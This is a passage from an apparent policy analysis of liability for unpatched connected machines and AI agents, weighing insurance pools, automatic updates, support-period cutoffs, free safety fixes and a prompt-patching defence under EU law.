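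Insurers can object that one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas most car crashes are unrelated. Suppose a million mowers share a flaw and their owners each pay €10 a year for cover. If an attacker hijacks 1 per cent of the mowers and one in ten of those injures someone, the 1,000 injuries, at €100,000 each, would cost €100 million, or ten years of premiums. Insurers would need a limit per attack, with an industry pool or the state covering losses above it. Insurers could also claim against the maker. If they refused to cover a badly maintained model, buyers would have a warning before an attack.

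### Automatic updates by default

Automatic installation would remove most of the cost that stops householders from patching. In the earlier mower example, the owner's cost would fall from €6 to €1, which reflects the risk of a faulty update. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will make automatic security updates the default for many new products, so a liability rule would mainly have to settle who is responsible when someone switches them off. That person should bear more responsibility for a later attack if the product's warning explained the danger.

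*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) proposes going further by charging customers more if they keep the right to refuse updates. In the paper's model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and increases the maker's profits. But it can make society worse off when automatic patching is cheap, partly because the maker's pricing drives some users away.

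Charging owners for the right to leave a machine unpatched works less well when the machine can injure strangers. A mower owner could pay the maker for this right, but the neighbour who bears part of the risk would receive nothing. Charging would also be unfair if the owner has a good reason to refuse an update, such as a fault that the maker has not fixed.

Automatic updates give one company the power to change every machine it has sold. An attacker who breaks into the update system gains the same power. In the SolarWinds attack, which Massacci and Di Tizio mention in their case against routine updating, attackers distributed malicious code through a software update. Updates can also fail without an attacker. August and colleagues cite QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million after inadequate testing missed an incompatibility with a software update.

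Makers that update machines automatically should have to release updates in stages, keep security fixes separate from new features where they can, and let the machine return to the previous version if an update fails. A maker that sends out a harmful update should pay for the damage, and the EU directive already makes that hard to avoid. With those limits, automatic updates are safer than relying on householders to install each patch.

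A delivery company needs a little more freedom so it can test each update on a few robots first. An owner who runs an agent on downloaded weights should let the program update automatically but choose when to change the model.

### A support period followed by shutdown or reduced function

The maker would state a support period at the time of sale, and the machine would move to a safer state when that period ended. A mower could keep cutting grass but disconnect from the internet. A delivery robot could first disable remote control, which was the source of most of its risk in the earlier example, and later stop operating on public pavements.

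Owners will reasonably complain that the maker is disabling something they bought. Suppose a €1,000 mower could last ten years and the maker ends support after five. Shutting it down would destroy about €500 of remaining use to avoid €50 of expected harm. The rule would also give makers a reason to choose short support periods, since every shutdown might bring them another sale.

Those figures are a strong reason not to shut down most household robots completely. Taking them offline would prevent most remote attacks, and owners would lose little. The law should allow a shutdown only if the machine can seriously injure people and has no safe way to work offline. Even then, the owner should be able to restore it by installing supported software from another company. A minimum support period would stop the maker from profiting by ending support early.

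If the maker could disable every mower with one message, an attacker might learn to send it. A cutoff date stored in each machine would be safer, and the maker could extend it with a verified update if it decides to continue support. The machine should also finish its current task before the cutoff takes effect, because a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a road creates a new danger.

Providers of hosted agents already apply a version of this rule when they switch off old models. The agents' owners mainly need enough notice and a way to move their data. The rule cannot work for downloaded weights, because the owner has a complete copy and can remove any expiry date. The developer can do little more than publish a warning.

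### No charge for safety-critical fixes

Charging for a patch discourages owners from installing it and raises the risk to everyone else. In the simplified model, if the maker adds a €7 charge to the €9 cost of installation, the share of unpatched robots rises from 30 to 40 per cent, and the chance that any unpatched robot is hijacked rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Averaged over all robots, patched and unpatched, expected harm to bystanders rises from €9 to €16 per robot, an increase equal to the charge.

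The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most makers to provide free security updates during the support period. This rule would also cover finished fixes that a maker offers only to paying customers after that period, as well as products and countries outside the Act. It should apply to any fix without which the machine could seriously injure someone, and a regulator should be able to overrule the maker's decision about which fixes qualify.

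Makers will pass the cost of writing and testing fixes on through higher prices. If this work costs €500,000 a year for a mower that has sold 100,000 units, the cost is €5 per mower a year, or €50 over ten years, a modest addition to a €1,000 price. But a maker with only 5,000 mowers in use would have to add €1,000 to the price of each and might leave the market.

The higher price at least lets buyers see the full cost before they choose. Small makers could also share a common software platform and split the cost of maintaining it. If that is not enough, the rule could ban makers only from withholding fixes that already exist. This narrower version would usually be enough for fleets, because a buyer such as a delivery company can negotiate a maintenance price in advance.

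A maker could evade the free-patch rule by not writing the patch. Sistany notes that the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act begin only when someone exploits a flaw, so a maker need not tell the authorities about a known flaw that no one has exploited. The rule would therefore work better if makers also had to keep records of confirmed flaws, and a court could inspect those records after an injury.

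The rule would change little for AI agents. A company that hosts an agent normally fixes its servers for all customers at once, and a customer who stops paying loses access to the agent. Fixes for open-source programs are usually free already. A company could still charge for installing them, because the owner would be paying for the installation work and not for access to the fix.

### A defence for prompt patching

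Under the last rule, an owner who dealt with updates promptly would not be liable in negligence for an attack that a missing patch made possible. Hamin, Brackett and Herr (2024), in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, call such protection a safe harbour when the law offers it to makers. They reviewed 123 works on software liability and found 40 that discussed whether liability rules should consider users' conduct, such as failing to patch. Nine endorsed the idea and two criticised it. Their sample was not representative, but it suggests that writers have neglected the owner's side of the problem.

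Security contracts offer a parallel. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2021) describes a contract under which a company can claim compensation from its security contractor only if its own effort passed a threshold. This requires that someone can check the company's effort after a break-in. For a mower, the maker can check its records to see whether automatic updates were on. A delivery company would itself have to record when it read each urgent notice, which robots it tested and what it switched off in the meantime.

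It would be better to require a decision within a day of an urgent notice, and judge the time for installation by the danger, than to set a single limit in days. Sistany reports that 60 to 70 per cent of flaws under active attack are still open after a week, however well organised the company is. A seven-day limit would therefore protect few companies from liability over the most dangerous flaws. Extending the limit to 45 days would protect companies that did nothing during an attack.

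Missing the threshold should not prove negligence either. If it did, the defence would encourage the blame-shifting that Massacci and Di Tizio criticise. An owner who waited because the patch had broken other people's robots should still be able to explain the delay.

In Lam's (2015) model, partial liability for the maker combined with a security standard works better than full liability with a contributory-negligence defence. This is another reason to be careful about defences based on the customer's conduct, because a rule that focuses on the customer's last mistake can leave the maker with too little incentive to prevent the flaw. The owner's defence should therefore protect only the owner, and the maker should not get a matching defence whenever an owner patches late.

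For a hosted agent, patching promptly would mean fixing problems in the parts the owner controls, for example by cancelling a stolen token or disconnecting an unsafe tool. The owner of an agent that runs on downloaded weights would also have to keep the program up to date and limit its access to accounts. A householder may be unable to tell which of several hundred security notices matter, so automatic updates of the program should be enough to establish the defence unless the owner received a specific warning.

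The rule could harm open-source software. If a careful owner is not liable and no company sold the agent, the victim's lawyer will look for someone else to sue, most obviously the volunteers who wrote the code. Hamin and colleagues found nine works that discussed making open-source developers liable, and none supported it. They argue that unpaid contributors might stop sharing code or submitting security fixes, and that a court would struggle to choose among the hundreds of people who may have worked on one program.

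The EU's open-source exemption answers the objection for volunteers but leaves the victim with no one to sue. A business that sells an agent built from free software can take responsibility for it. If someone assembles an agent at home and it controls a machine that can seriously injure people, the better solution is to deny the owner the defence. The owner chose to connect the agent to the machine and can insure against the risk, whereas the injured person had no part in either decision.
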